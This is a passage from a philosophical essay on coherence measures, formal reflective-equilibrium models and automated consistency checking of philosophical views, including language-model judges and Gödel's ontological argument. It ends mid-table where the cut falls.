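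The figure of 0.06 for the absurd consequence is the credence people gave it before anyone accepted it. If a sincere bullet-biter now gives the theory a credence of 0.90 and the consequence 0.95, Shogenji's ratio falls from 16.7 to 1.05, the Douven–Meijs measure from 0.86 to 0.05 and Fitelson's measure from 0.99 to 0.67. The large bonus disappears because the consequence no longer surprises them. Overlap, however, rises from 0.83 to 0.95.

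A grader who uses the bullet-biter's own credences therefore removes most of the reward for absurdity, but people could then make their views more coherent just by announcing that their claims support one another. Two unrelated claims with credences of 0.5 have a Shogenji ratio of 1. If the person who holds them declares that either claim would make the other 90% likely, the ratio rises to 1.8, and the new credences are still consistent.

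The grader could use everyone else's probabilities instead, but then absurd claims would again raise a view's score. Those probabilities are also hard to obtain. Grilo's survey, for instance, collected credences in single claims, but the measures also require the probability that two claims are both true, and few people have a considered opinion about that.

### Whether coherence makes truth more likely

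We might tolerate these faults if more coherent views were at least more likely to be true. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann explain when coherence should raise our confidence. They imagine three witnesses to a murder. One reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports is impressive if each witness observed a different fact, but not if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

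When a bullet-biter accepts a consequence only because their theory entails it, the agreement between theory and consequence provides no new evidence for either. It would provide some if the consequence also seemed plausible on its own, or if somebody who had never heard of the theory had argued for it.

Even with independent sources, higher coherence doesn't always mean a higher probability of truth. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, each of n independent sources reports one claim, and all the sources are equally reliable. Let x be the chance that a source reports a false claim divided by the chance that it reports a true one. It is 0 for a source that never reports falsehoods and 1 for a source that reports at random. Once all the reports are in, the probability that every claim is true is

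a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

where a₀ is the prior probability that all the claims are true and aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of them are false.

Suppose two sets of three claims each have a 10% prior probability that all three are true. In the clustered set, there is a 20% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 70% chance that all three are false. In the scattered set, there is a 90% chance that exactly two claims are false.

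| | Clustered set | Scattered set |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji's ratio | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Overlap | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Probability of truth with good sources (x = 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probability of truth with poor sources (x = 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The Douven–Meijs and Fitelson measures also rank the clustered set higher. That set is more likely to be true when the sources are poor, but the scattered set is more likely to be true when they are good, because a false report would require two sources to be wrong at once. A measure that ranked the scattered set higher would be wrong when the sources are poor, and a tie would be wrong in both cases.

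Bovens and Hartmann used a pair of three-claim sets with this property to prove that no measure of coherence always tracks the probability of truth. This holds even if the sources are independent and somewhat reliable, and even if the comparison keeps the sources' reliability and the claims' prior probability fixed.

Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who give the same report when we are unsure whether they are reliable. He kept the chance of reliability fixed and let the prior probability of the claim vary. Suppose each witness either knows who committed a crime or picks a suspect at random, and both name John. If each witness has a 50% chance of knowing, the probability that John is guilty is 0.93 with ten equally likely suspects and 0.90 with two. If the chance of knowing is only 20%, the order reverses, and the probability is 0.58 with ten suspects and 0.69 with two. Shogenji's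 ratio is 10 with ten suspects and 2 with two, whatever the chance of knowing, so it gives the wrong ranking when that chance is 20%.

Olsson's theorem applies only to measures whose score for two identical reports depends on how probable the reported claim is. It doesn't apply to the overlap measure, which is always 1 for identical reports, but Bovens and Hartmann's theorem does.

An older result is that coherence can strengthen credibility that sources already have but cannot create it. If two witnesses are independent and neither report alone makes a claim more likely, the two reports together don't make it more likely either, however well they agree. This supports Beisbart and Brun's requirement that some considered judgments be independently credible. If a person's judgment that random killing is required has no credibility to begin with, fitting it into a coherent system does not make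 it credible.

Coherence still has some value despite the impossibility results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations in which higher coherence usually came with higher probability on almost every established measure. Dietrich and Moretti (2005), in *On coherent sets and the transmission of confirmation*, prove that evidence for one hypothesis also supports others that are sufficiently coherent with it on measures such as Olsson's and Fitelson's. Some critics reject the assumptions behind the impossibility results. Huemer, for example, thinks the standard definition of independence is wrong. Others want to hold more fixed when comparing two sets, but if they hold enough fixed, coherence will track truth by definition.

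Bovens and Hartmann drew a more modest conclusion from their own result, that some sets of reports cannot be ranked against each other by coherence. They compare our confidence in a set of reports with the confidence we would have if all the reports were equivalent, and call one set more coherent than another only if it does better on this comparison at every level of reliability. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* gives the example of a search for a corpse in Tokyo, on a map with 100 squares. Two reports that each place the corpse within 20 squares, with ten squares in common, are neither more nor less coherent than two reports that each place it within 35 squares, with 20 in common.

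Their method does rank the sets in the tests above, and it agrees with overlap every time. It ranks "A or Q" and "B or Q" above A and B, the theory with its absurd consequence above the theory with the platitude, and the person who rejects the theory and its absurd consequence above the one who accepts both. Leaving some sets unranked therefore doesn't protect the method from escape clauses.

### Rewarding content directly

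In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James distinguished two aims of inquiry, believing truths and avoiding errors. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors could succeed by believing only tautologies, and someone who cared only about believing truths could succeed by believing everything, including contradictions. One could try to balance the two aims with a score that adds a reward for content to a reward for probable truth.

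This requires a measure of content. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap defined the content of a claim as 1 minus its probability, so less probable claims have more content. A tautology has a content of 0, as it should. But a contradiction has a probability of 0 and therefore a content of 1, the highest possible. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result and said that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

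Luciano Floridi tried to avoid the result by measuring how far a statement is from the actual facts. For a statement that joins simple claims with "and", the error is the share of those claims that are false, and the informativeness is 1 minus the square of the error. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, shows that this doesn't work either. "It is raining and it is not raining" contains one true claim and one false one, so its error is 1/2 and its informativeness is 0.75. "It is raining and it is windy" scores 0 on a dry, still day, although it could have been true. Coghill proposes a replacement that gives contradictions and tautologies no informativeness. But philosophers can't calculate any score of this kind, because they don't know the facts it requires.

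Defining content as 1 − P, where P is a claim's probability, causes trouble even if the score also rewards truth. Suppose a claim scores P + q(1 − P), where q is the weight on content. If q is below 1, a tautology scores highest. If q is above 1, a contradiction does. If q is exactly 1, every claim gets the same score. No weight produces a sensible compromise, because any gain in content is an equal loss in probability.

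Isaac Levi, who developed his approach from *Gambling with Truth* (1967) onwards, avoided this by measuring content separately from probability. The investigator begins with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Each answer x has a probability P(x) and a number M(x), which represents how much content one gains by ruling x out. Both sets of numbers sum to 1. Levi's rule is to reject x if

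P(x) < q × M(x)

where q is a number from 0 to 1 that represents boldness. The investigator then believes that one of the remaining answers is true.

The rule follows from adding the two rewards. If the remaining answers have total probability P and total M-value M, the score is P + q(1 − M). Keeping an answer x adds P(x) to this score and subtracts q × M(x), so x is worth keeping unless P(x) is less than q × M(x).

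For example, suppose the police know that exactly one of three people robbed a bank. The probability of guilt is 0.5 for Ann, 0.3 for Ben and 0.2 for Cal. Ruling out any one of them is equally informative, so each has an M-value of 1/3.

| Boldness q | Cut-off q × M | Rejected | Conclusion | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | Nobody | One of the three did it | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Cal | Ann or Ben did it | 0.8 |
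| 1 | 0.33 | Ben and Cal | Ann did it | 0.5 |

At q = 0.75, "Ann or Ben did it" scores 0.8 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1.05. Both "Ann did it" and "one of the three did it" score 1. The rule therefore penalizes claiming too little as well as too much.

Giving too much weight to content has bad results even within Levi's limits. At q = 1, the police conclude that Ann did it although she is as likely to be innocent as guilty. If q rises above 1.5, the cut-off exceeds even Ann's probability, so the rule rejects all three suspects and the police believe a contradiction. This cannot happen when q is at most 1. The probabilities and the M-values both sum to 1, so some answer must have a probability at least as high as its M-value.

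A bullet-biter can use the same rule to check how far the evidence supports them. Grilo's survey implies a probability for each of the four claims about population ethics being the false one. With equal M-values and q = 0.75, the cut-off is 0.1875, and only the denial of the repugnant conclusion (56%) and benign addition (25%) have a higher probability of being false. The rule therefore keeps non-anti-egalitarianism and transitivity, and leaves open whether to accept the repugnant conclusion or reject benign addition. At q = 1 the cut-off is 0.25, and the rule recommends accepting the repugnant conclusion, but only because the unrounded figure for benign addition is 24.9%.

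Hess and Levine's indecisiveness term rewards certainty about anything, and formal models of reflective equilibrium reward systematicity, which is roughly how much a theory explains with few principles. Levi's rule rewards only ruling out answers to a particular question, so the wording of the question matters. Suppose the police divide "Ann did it" into "Ann did it alone" and "Ann did it with outside help", each with a probability of 0.25, and give all four answers an M-value of 1/4. At q = 1 the rule now rejects only Cal, so Ben is a suspect again although the police have learned nothing about him. They can prevent this by splitting Ann's M-value between her two answers, but only if they have already decided that whether she had help is a detail and not part of the question.

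## What a formal score for reflective equilibrium penalizes

The probabilistic measures of coherence depend only on the view a person ends up with. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) proposed a score that also compares that view with the person's starting judgments. This should make it harder to become coherent by abandoning judgments, but whether it does depends on how a grader weights the parts of the score.

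### How the model works

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and their negations, connected by a fixed set of valid arguments.

A person's commitments are the sentences on the list that they accept. They may leave some sentences undecided, but they cannot accept both a sentence and its negation. Their commitments may still contain a contradiction that only shows up through the arguments. A theory is also a set of sentences from the list, called its principles, but it must be free of both kinds of contradiction. Its consequences are all the sentences on the list that follow from its principles, including the principles themselves.

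The person starts with their initial commitments and picks the theory that scores best with those commitments. They then pick the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because no step lowers the score and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. It may miss the best combination because it changes only one of the two at a time.

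The score is

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

where the three weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. (Z and A are scores here, not the worlds of population ethics.) The parts are:

- Account, A = 1 − (a/N)², measures how well the theory and the commitments match.
- Systematicity, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², rewards having few principles and many consequences.
- Faithfulness, F = 1 − (f/N)², measures how much of the starting point survives.

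N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations. The theory has p principles and c consequences. A theory with no principles gets a systematicity of 0. The numbers a and f are sums of penalties.

| Part of the score | Situation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The theory contradicts a commitment | 1 |
| Account | The theory is silent about a commitment | 1 |
| Account | The person has no view on a consequence of the theory | 0.3 |
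| Faithfulness | The person reverses an initial commitment | 1 |
| Faithfulness | The person suspends an initial commitment | 1 |
| Faithfulness | The person adds a new commitment | 0 |

Reversing a judgment therefore lowers faithfulness no more than suspending it does. If the theory implies that the judgment is false, reversing it scores higher, because suspending it also incurs a 0.3 penalty for having no view on a consequence of the theory. Beisbart, Betz and Brun included that penalty partly to encourage people to accept what follows from their existing commitments, but it applies equally when what follows is absurd.

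A different problem with systematicity is that a theory with one principle gets a perfect 1 even if it implies nothing except itself, because p − 1 = 0.

In one of the paper's examples, a person starts with sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5 from a list of seven. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5, while sentence 2 implies 5 but contradicts 4. In the best end state, the person adopts sentence 1 as their only principle and rejects sentence 2. This is a sensible way to remove the contradiction, but the person rejects sentence 2 only because it fits fewer of their other commitments. They would reject it even if they were surer of it than of anything else, because the model doesn't include confidence. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

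### Three ways to end up

Five sentences express the conflict in population ethics: the principles of benign addition and non-anti-egalitarianism, and the claims "A+ is better than A", "Z is better than A+" and "Z is better than A". The arguments linking them come from the original example, with transitivity assumed. The person starts by accepting both principles and denying that Z is better than A.

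| End state | Theory | Commitments | A | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment suspended | Both principles | Both principles and the two verdicts about A+, with no view on whether Z is better than A | 0.9964 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Thin theory | "Z is not better than A" | Only that sentence | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Bold theory | Both principles | All five sentences | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The two principles have five consequences, so their systematicity is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. Someone who holds the thin theory has suspended two of three initial commitments, so the faithfulness of their position is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84.

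The next table gives the total scores. The upper row uses the weights from the original paper, and the lower row uses alternative weights that Freivogel tried in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023).

| αA, αS, αF | Judgment suspended | Thin theory | Bold theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.982 |

With the original weights, the thin theory has the highest score on this list, tied with two combinations that are almost as thin. The person began with two general principles and a verdict, and now believes only that Z is not better than A. The step-by-step process ends in the same place. The person first adopts "Z is not better than A" as their theory, then drops both principles because the theory doesn't imply them. The thin theory scores higher than the bold one whenever αS is more than three times αF.

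With the other weights, the bold theory wins, and the person bites the bullet. But rejecting benign addition or non-anti-egalitarianism instead would score the same, since each option reverses one initial commitment. The model breaks such ties at random, so whether this person accepts the repugnant conclusion depends on chance.

Suspending judgment never beats the bold theory here. That seems fair, because this hedger accepts two principles but refuses to say what follows from them. But another form of hedging can win. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, one of the best end states has benign addition as its theory, keeps non-anti-egalitarianism as a commitment that the theory doesn't explain, and has no commitment about the repugnant conclusion. Each of the three moves therefore wins under some choice of weights.

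The result also depends on how the list is worded. If the list also includes the total view as a single sentence, that sentence implies both principles and gets a systematicity of 1. Accepting the total view, and with it the repugnant conclusion, then scores highest under the original weights, at 0.997 against 0.989 for the thin theory. Adding the average view as another sentence creates a new tie, because the average view implies everything the person started with except benign addition.

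### Repairing the score

The flaw in systematicity can be fixed. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) discusses several alternative measures. One counts only the consequences that aren't principles and divides by N − 1, which gives the thin theory a systematicity of 0 and the pair of principles (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75.

We can penalize reversing a judgment more than suspending it by using a scale that Freivogel uses to compare different people's commitments. The scale adds 2 for each contradiction and 1 for each case where only one person has a view, then divides the total by 2N. Applied to faithfulness, it gives a score of 0.99 for suspending one judgment and 0.96 for reversing it.

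| Version of the score, with the original weights | Judgment suspended | Thin theory | Bold theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| New systematicity | 0.857 | 0.434 | 0.859 |
| New systematicity and new faithfulness | 0.860 | 0.446 | 0.859 |

Repairing systematicity makes the bold theory win instead of the thin one. Repairing faithfulness as well makes hedging win. The winners in the last two rows stay the same with weights of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25.

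The new systematicity measure also has a flaw: someone can add an unrelated principle that implies nothing further without lowering their score, because the numbers of principles and consequences both rise by one. Freivogel and Cacean list six requirements for a good measure, one of which is that such additions should lower the score of a theory that has other consequences. None of their proposals meets all six, though the most sophisticated meets five. Freivogel and Cacean don't yet recommend replacing the original measure, partly because nobody has run simulations with the alternatives.

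### What happens in simulations

A single example may be unusual, but Freivogel and Cacean ran the model on 576,000 set-ups. They generated 200 random sets of arguments, with six to nine sentences each, and gave each set 20 random starting points. They combined these with 36 choices of weights, from 0.1 to 0.8, and four variants of the model. The quadratic variants use the formulas above, while the linear ones leave out the squares. In two of the variants, the person considers every alternative at each step, and in the other two they can change their view of only one sentence at a time.

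The table describes the highest-scoring end states when the person considers every alternative. The figures for perfect scores come from the chapter *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, and those for consistency from the chapter *Consistency*.

| Share of the best end states with | Quadratic | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect systematicity | 72.7% | 87.5% |
| Perfect account | 11.5% | 27.5% |
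| Perfect faithfulness | 11.5% | 28.8% |
| Consistent commitments | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| One principle and one commitment | 0.9% | 8.1% |

Only a one-principle theory can have perfect systematicity, and nearly three-quarters of the best end states in the quadratic model had such a theory. The chapter on extreme values suggests that the flaw in the measure may be responsible. But states as thin as the one in the example, with a single principle and a single commitment, were rare in the quadratic model, making up 2% to 3% of the best end states at the weights closest to the original ones and no more than 12% at any weights. In the linear model, their share reached 47% at some weights that gave faithfulness only 0.1. Random arguments may also be a poor guide to philosophy, where people choose which sentences to put on the list.

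The weights matter most in the linear variants. When the theory contradicts an initial commitment, revising the commitment to match the theory adds αA/N to the score for account and subtracts αF/N for faithfulness. If αA is larger, the revision always raises the total score, and Freivogel and Cacean prove that the commitments in the best end states then match the theory exactly. If αF is larger, every initial commitment survives, including any that contradict each other. A small change in the weights can therefore decide whether the person removes any contradictions among the initial commitments, which were inconsistent in about 45% of the random starting points. In the quadratic variants, changing the weights has a more gradual effect.

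People who revise their views piece by piece often miss the best end state. According to the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, 76% of the quadratic model's end states were among the best when the person considered every alternative, compared with 33% when they changed one sentence at a time. Overall, Freivogel and Cacean found no variant that was best at everything, and they advise choosing one to suit the application.

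### Whether people converge

If good reasoning led everyone to the same view, a high score would be better evidence for that view. Freivogel tested whether different starting points lead to the same view, using 13,000 random sets of arguments, two random starting points for each, and weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. He counted only ideal end states, in which the score is the highest possible and the commitments match the theory exactly. About half of the starting points led to at least one. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one ideal end state, and the two end states were the same in 648 of those pairs (27%).

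Weaker forms of agreement were more common. Only 7% of the pairs had compatible commitments at the start, meaning one person could accept both sets without contradiction. Among the ideal end states, 31% of the pairs were compatible.

Freivogel also ran 30 sets of arguments from all 2,186 possible starting points. A median of 870 starting points led to an ideal end state, but they led to only about 22 different end states. He concludes that the method doesn't let people justify any set of commitments they like. But in all 30 cases, every sentence on the list was accepted in some ideal end state and rejected in another. Freivogel doesn't consider this a serious problem, because people who discover such disagreements can revise their views further, which the model doesn't represent. It is a problem for a grader, who would have to give full approval to both answers to every question on the list.

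Agreement rose more when systematicity had more weight. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, the second being for systematicity, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18% to 57%, and there were about 16 different ideal end states. With weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, the share rose only from 13% to 23%, and there were about 55 end states. Freivogel thinks the demand for systematic theories rules out many of the views on which people could differ. But people can also become compatible by saying less. His measure of similarity, which counts a difference when only one person has a view, rose less, from 0.59 to 0.67 with the first set of weights and from 0.54 to 0.55 with the second.

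Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) are less optimistic in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. In their own model, every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but a community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria.

### Bad starting points

Critics have argued since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it preserves people's initial prejudices. A faithfulness term seems to give the score the same fault. In Kelly and McGrath's example, a person who believes in random killing would lose points for giving up that belief.

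Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative the method is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. They include the term because of concerns about independent credibility and staying on topic, which Beisbart and Brun also raise. The other terms can also outweigh faithfulness. In another of their examples, the person drops an initial commitment because the best theory doesn't imply it. A belief in random killing that fits nothing else the person thinks could disappear in the same way. However, a true belief that fits nothing else could disappear too, and a belief in killing that follows from the person's favourite principle would survive.

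The reply shows that the method need not be conservative, but it gives no reason to choose any particular weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, they depend on the topic, or each person may choose their own. In the last case, a person could choose weights that favour the view they already want to hold. Lowering the weight on faithfulness also has a drawback, because it lets the thin theory win in the five-sentence example.

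If only faithfulness matters, the initial commitments are already optimal, even if they contradict each other. If only account matters and the initial commitments are consistent, the person can use the whole list as a theory and add whatever follows from it. In these cases, the score gives no reason to hedge, delete claims or bite bullets, but also no reason to correct a mistake. If faithfulness counts for nothing while the other two terms count, Freivogel and Cacean note that the best end states are exactly those with a single principle and commitments that match its consequences. "Z is not better than A" would then tie with every other one-principle theory, whatever the person believed at the start.

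### Accepting the most probable complete theory

A probabilistic version of reflective equilibrium uses credences instead of a faithfulness term. A person is in equilibrium if they accept exactly what follows from a maximally comprehensive theory and give that theory a higher credence than any equally comprehensive rival.

If "maximally comprehensive" means answering every question on the list, thin theories are no longer eligible. Unlike the conservative baselines, this proposal can require a person to give up an initial judgment, and it accounts for their confidence in it. With the probabilities derived from Grilo's survey, the most probable complete theory includes the repugnant conclusion. Someone who thinks each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one has no single most probable theory, so they cannot reach equilibrium by hedging evenly.

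But the winning theory only has to be more probable than each rival, so it can still be less probable than the rivals combined. Suppose a person is certain of transitivity and gives a 40% chance that the repugnant conclusion is true, a 30% chance that benign addition is false, and a 30% chance that non-anti-egalitarianism is false. Under the proposal, they should accept the repugnant conclusion, although they think it is probably false. With equal M-values and a boldness of 0.75, Levi's rule would leave all three options open. The proposal also depends entirely on the person's credences, so someone who is confident that random killing is required would have to accept a theory that requires it.

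### Thagard's measure

The philosopher Paul Thagard treats coherence as a matter of satisfying as many constraints as possible. A person divides a list of claims into accepted and rejected ones. A positive constraint connects two claims that fit together, which the person satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint connects two claims that conflict, which the person satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Some claims, such as observations in science, also have a constraint that favours accepting them. Each constraint has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the satisfied ones. Beisbart and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't separate a person's commitments from their theory.

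We add "Z is not better than A" to the five sentences above as a separate claim. We link each principle to its verdict about A+, and each of those verdicts to "Z is better than A", which gives four positive constraints, each of weight 1. The contradiction between the two claims comparing Z with A has a weight of 2. For each of the three initial commitments, a constraint of weight 1 favours accepting it.

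The total weight is 9. The best division accepts everything except "Z is not better than A" and scores 8. If the person deletes that claim from the list, its two constraints disappear, and accepting the remaining five sentences scores 6 out of 6. Thagard's measure penalizes the deletion, because the score falls from 8 to 6. A grader who divided the score by the total weight, to avoid favouring long lists, would reward the deletion, because the result would rise from 89% to 100%.

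## Automated consistency checking of philosophical views

Formal models of reflective equilibrium require a list of sentences and the arguments connecting them, and until recently a person had to write both. Language models can now draft them from ordinary prose, so a developer can build a program that checks a philosophical view for conflicts, prompts for a revision and checks again, hundreds of times if necessary.

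### A checking loop

Suppose someone has written an essay that defends all four claims about population ethics. A checking program could work like this:

1. A language model reads the essay and lists its claims.
2. A model writes related questions, such as paraphrases, negations and particular cases. Here it might write "Is A+ better than A?", "Is Z better than A+?" and "Is Z better than A?"
3. The program puts each question to the author. If the author is a language model, each question goes to a fresh session, where the model can't see its other answers.
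4. Ordinary code compares the answers. Yes, yes and no violate transitivity.
5. The program reports the clash and the claims behind it.
6. The author revises the essay and the program starts again. It stops when it finds no more clashes.

The fresh sessions in step 3 make a large difference. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and asked how likely each event was. Like Paleka and colleagues, they measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee. When they asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B about one event per session, the profit averaged 0.002 per unit staked. When they asked about all 14 events at once, it fell almost to zero. So a single long query mostly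 tests whether a model can write a consistent list, while separate sessions test whether it gives the same view each time someone asks.

Step 4 is hard because any three of the four claims are consistent, so a program that compares claims in pairs or threes will never find the conflict. An essay with 100 claims has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking a set of credences for every possible inconsistency is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no method to do it quickly in all cases. A checker therefore has to choose which combinations to examine. The questions about A, A+ and Z help because they turn a conflict among four general claims into three short answers that a few lines of code can compare.

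### The work behind each repair

The program stops after any of the following repairs, at least until it asks more questions.

| Repair | What the author changes | A question for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Lower every credence from 0.9 to 0.75 | A few numbers | How likely is the repugnant conclusion if the three principles are true? |
| Add "in most cases" to benign addition | Three words, and the answer about A and A+ | Why is this addition an exception? |
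| Accept the repugnant conclusion | One claim, and the answer about A and Z | None that would reveal a contradiction |
| Distinguish two kinds of well-being | The meaning of "well-being" and the description of all three worlds | Does one person's minute of music outweigh comfort for a million people? |

The last repair uses John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. Suppose the life in A contains love, art and discovery, while lives barely worth living contain only mild comfort, and that any amount of the higher goods outweighs any amount of comfort. Z has lost all the higher goods, so its total is no longer greater than that of A+, and non-anti-egalitarianism doesn't imply that Z is better. The author can keep all three principles and still deny the repugnant conclusion.

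This view has problems of its own. It implies that a minute of music for one person outweighs any amount of comfort for everyone else. It also implies that a vast crowd, each with one minute of music and little else, would be better than A. But the author has said something new about why A seems better than Z, and the next round of questions can test it.

Coming up with that distinction requires thinking about what makes a life good, but a program can find the easier repairs by trial and error. Accepting, rejecting or leaving open each of the four claims gives 81 possible combinations. If the checker's only constraint is that the four claims cannot all be true, 80 of the 81 pass, so a random guess almost always works.

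### A contradiction in Gödel's argument for God

Software finds contradictions most reliably when people have already written the claims in a formal language. Its best-known success in philosophy concerns an argument that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1970. Gödel took the idea of a positive property as basic, defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property, and argued from a few axioms that such a being necessarily exists.

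Benzmüller and Paleo (2016), in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, reported that these axioms contradict one another. An automated theorem prover called Leo-II had found the contradiction. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Gödel called a property an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. He didn't require the thing to have the essence itself.
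2. Nothing is different from itself. A property that nothing has implies every property, because there is no exception. So self-difference is an essence of everything.
3. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. Nothing has self-difference, so nothing has necessary existence.
4. One axiom makes necessary existence positive, and another makes positive whatever a positive property necessarily implies. Since nothing can have necessary existence, it implies self-difference, which must therefore be positive.
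5. Self-difference also implies its own negation, self-identity, so both are positive. But a further axiom allows only one of a property and its negation to be positive.

*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) proves the inconsistency again in a different system.

One extra clause, that an essence must be a property the thing has, removes the contradiction. The logician Dana Scott, to whom Gödel had shown his notes, included this clause in his own version of the argument. According to Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Scott found the clause natural and didn't know about the contradiction. The clause also appears in some of Gödel's earlier notes. It is therefore a clear case of a qualifier that someone wanted for reasons unrelated to the contradiction. Benzmüller and Scott also examine a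 different repair, which changes what it means for one property to imply another, and both repairs pass a consistency check.

A model finder does the opposite of a theorem prover, searching for a case in which all the axioms are true. One such case proves that they are consistent. The model finder Nitpick found one for the repaired axioms, with a single possible world containing a single object. In that world a property is positive exactly when the object has it, so the object has every positive property and counts as God-like, even if it is a pebble.

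A certificate of this kind is a complete proof of consistency, however small the case. But it gives no reason to believe the axioms, and it doesn't show that "positive" means what Gödel had in mind. It also doesn't reveal unwelcome consequences. Benzmüller (2022), in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, reports that Scott's version implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, which is called modal collapse. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) remarks that one might conclude from this that there is no free will. The tiny case has only one possible world, so whatever is true there is true in all possible worlds, and modal collapse holds automatically. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) shows that one version of the argument allows only a single world.

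Anyone who keeps Scott's axioms after learning this is biting a bullet, and the certificate still holds. The alternatives include versions by the philosophers Anderson and Fitting, which avoid the collapse and which provers have also verified. Benzmüller's experiments also led to a much simpler argument with three assumptions: self-difference is not positive, whatever a positive property implies is positive, and being God-like is positive. If nothing were God-like, being God-like would imply self-difference, which would then be positive, contradicting the first assumption, so something is God-like. This shorter version makes it obvious that a sceptic should question the assumption that being God-like is positive.

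### Whether consistent judges are better judges

Most philosophy is too informal for a theorem prover, so researchers check whether a model's judgments in ordinary language are consistent with each other. They need a separate measure of philosophical skill to learn whether models that pass these checks also tend to be good at philosophy.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) have experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and critics can often agree that a particular objection misses the point. The dataset, called LMCA, pairs short position texts with critiques that an expert has rated from 0 to 1. A model rates the same critiques, and whenever it orders two critiques of the same position differently from the expert, its error increases by the difference between the expert's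 two ratings. The best model in the original ranking, GPT-5, had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

Oesterheld used this dataset to test whether more consistent judges are also more accurate. He had models reword critiques slightly, approved 398 of the rewrites by hand, and collected 20 to 40 ratings of each version. A good judge should rate a critique and its rewrite about the same. He then compared inconsistency with judging error, first across models given the same prompt, then across randomly generated prompts for a single model. A positive correlation means that less consistent judges also made larger errors.

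| Comparison | Pearson correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models, with one outlier removed | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| The models including the outlier | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 116 set-ups of GPT-5 Nano | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| 105 set-ups of Claude Haiku 3 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The outlier was about ten times as inconsistent as the next model, so removing it is defensible, but the result across models clearly depends on that choice. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, was about 0.35 either way. Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in judging error. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models Oesterheld tested, yet its error in the original LMCA ranking was the same as for random ratings.

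Oesterheld considers the comparison across prompts more important, since a developer can change a prompt. Choosing the most consistent prompt is a crude form of training on consistency. It would tend to pick slightly better judges for GPT-5 Nano but would have made almost no difference for Haiku 3. Anthropic has retired Haiku 3, so he can't collect more data on it. He calls the experiment small and preliminary and says he is writing a fuller paper.

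One example in the dataset shows how a judge can be consistent but wrong. It is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises, namely that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. One critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05, because a report of someone's moral belief is not itself a moral claim. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Rewording the critique would probably not have changed that rating much, so the test would have counted the mistake as consistent.

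*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small models as judges of AI responses. Over three repeated ratings, Llama 3 gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 did so 92.3% of the time, though Llama 3 agreed less with human ratings. Results from two models can't establish a general pattern, but they show that the more consistent judge can be the worse one.

### Why a constant rating must not look perfect

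Constant answers can pass a rewording test for ratings just as they do for probabilities. This was a problem for Oesterheld because some of his random prompts contained only examples with very low ratings, which could lead a model to give low ratings to everything. He therefore divided the inconsistency by the variance of the judge's ratings across the whole dataset.

The following made-up judges each rate four critiques and then their rewrites.

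| Judge | Critiques | Rewrites | Average squared difference | Variance of ratings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
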